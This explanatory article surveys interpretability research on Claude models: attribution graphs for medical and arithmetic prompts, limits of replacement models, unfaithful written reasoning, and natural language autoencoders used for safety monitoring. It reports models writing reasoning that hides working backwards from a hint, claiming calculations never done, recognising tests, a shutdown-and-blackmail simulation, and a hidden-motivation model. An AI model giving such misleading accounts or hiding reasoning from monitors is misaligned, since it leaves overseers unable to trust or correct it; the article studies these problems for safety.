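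A traced computation can also agree with what an expert expects. Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model for one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances.

The graph showed that the pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned it. Those features led the model to typical symptoms of the condition, including visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. Features for these disorders had also been active from the start, so the model had apparently represented both possible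 diagnoses.

The researchers chose this textbook case as a demonstration. They found that the model often used many rules of thumb at once in medical questions, and some looked less clinically sound than others. For a patient with a sudden severe headache, features for a brain haemorrhage led the model to suggest asking about neck stiffness, but features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely. A doctor who saw only the haemorrhage features might therefore overestimate how much of the model's computation was medically sound.

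### A useful explanation for about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those they explained only a small part of what the model did. Understanding a graph also took a few hours, even for a prompt of only a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's summary.

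Some failures come from holding the attention layers fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, giving 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced its answer, B, mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". That feature did contribute, but it did not explain how the model selected 1945, which depended on attention. The team later extended the method to cover attention. Another prompt, with scrambled spelling, asked for malicious software. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

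Feature labels are unusually easy to check in arithmetic because two-digit addition has only 10,000 problems if each number runs from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran all of them and plotted when each feature was active. The plots exposed mistakes in labels the researchers had based on ordinary text. For example, they had taken a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't test every prompt about a topic like medicine, so similar mistakes there would be harder to find.

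### A replacement that computes differently

The most serious objection to the method is that the replacement model may reach the same result by different steps. Training makes the transcoder imitate each layer's output, not just the final answer, but this doesn't ensure that the features interact as the original neurons do.

Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example, in which a model completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other in later layers. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this chain, because one of its features can write directly to many layers. If the original model works through the chain, the simpler graph misdescribes it. The training penalty may encourage such simplifications, since it is lower for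 one feature with many outputs than for several features in sequence.

They also measured how well the replacement predicts the effects of changes. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew substantially in later layers.

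Without error nodes or fixed attention, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts where the original was very confident, which made the test fairly hard.

The interventions reduce the uncertainty because they change the original model. Their main weakness is that they are coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and often chose the layer where the change had the most effect. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence. For addition, these tests strongly support separate routes for size and last digit, but they don't confirm every connection in the graph.

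### Written reasoning before and after an answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering, often called a chain of thought, can be part of the computation because the model uses its earlier words as input when it produces later ones. If Claude had written out the longhand method first, the same explanation might have been accurate.

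Even so, the reasoning a model writes before its answer can be misleading. In one problem described in Anthropic's summary, Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, and its written steps matched features for the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of a large number and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. That is weak evidence on its own, because their method misses much of what happens in the network. Prompts that included a hint about the final answer provide better evidence. With these, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to it, but its written reasoning presented them as an ordinary calculation.

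A user who saw only the text would have trouble telling these cases apart. Researchers have devised measures of faithfulness for written reasoning, and Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), proposes a way to check whether those measures are reliable.

There is no general reason to expect explanations to become more faithful as they become more plausible. A model that imitates human explanations better could describe carrying the 1 more clearly and still add by estimating. Both qualities can improve together if developers work on both, and Sun proposes two methods meant to produce faithful, coherent and helpful explanations.

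More capable models may also leave more out of their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In such cases, a model's written reasoning may be accurate but omit the consideration that decided its answer.

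### Translating internal activity into text

A newer approach tries to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language without relying on the model's own account. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study. The second receives an activation, a list of numbers from inside the first, and writes a description of it. The third tries to reconstruct the numbers from this description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for making the reconstruction close to the original.

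This tests the description in a way that written explanations normally aren't tested, because a description that omits important information should lead to a poor reconstruction. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that training does not explicitly reward text that is faithful or that people can understand. In principle, the second and third copies could develop a private code, like the comma counts in Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations. The text would then allow a good reconstruction while its ordinary meaning misled a human reader.

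In all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the descriptions revealed more as training went on about what a model could infer from a conversation, such as a user's occupation. This is evidence that the ordinary meaning of the text carries information. It doesn't show that the model used that information in its answer, since an activation can contain facts that don't affect what the model does next.

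When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the method described it as planning to end with "rabbit" before it began the line. This agrees with an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" at the same point, and when they suppressed them, the model ended its line with "habit" instead. The two studies used different models, but both give evidence that the model planned its rhyme before writing the line.

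Anthropic's researchers also used the method to look for things that don't appear in models' written output during safety tests. In one simulation, a model encounters an engineer's plan to shut it down and information it could use for blackmail. Some descriptions included phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing similar.

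In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that it recognised the test. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. The low figure for conversations suggests that the method does not produce such descriptions for every kind of text. A comparison with real programming work would be more informative, because the programming problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests.

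Another experiment used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to have a hidden motivation, so the researchers knew the correct answer. The motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI agents tried to identify the motivation without access to the training data. They succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

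The descriptions can also be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text given to the model. A person can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods. As of May 2026, the method also generated hundreds of tokens for every activation, which made it impractical for reading whole transcripts or monitoring a model throughout training.

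By December 2026, Anthropic was monitoring models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey explains in an update that the interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
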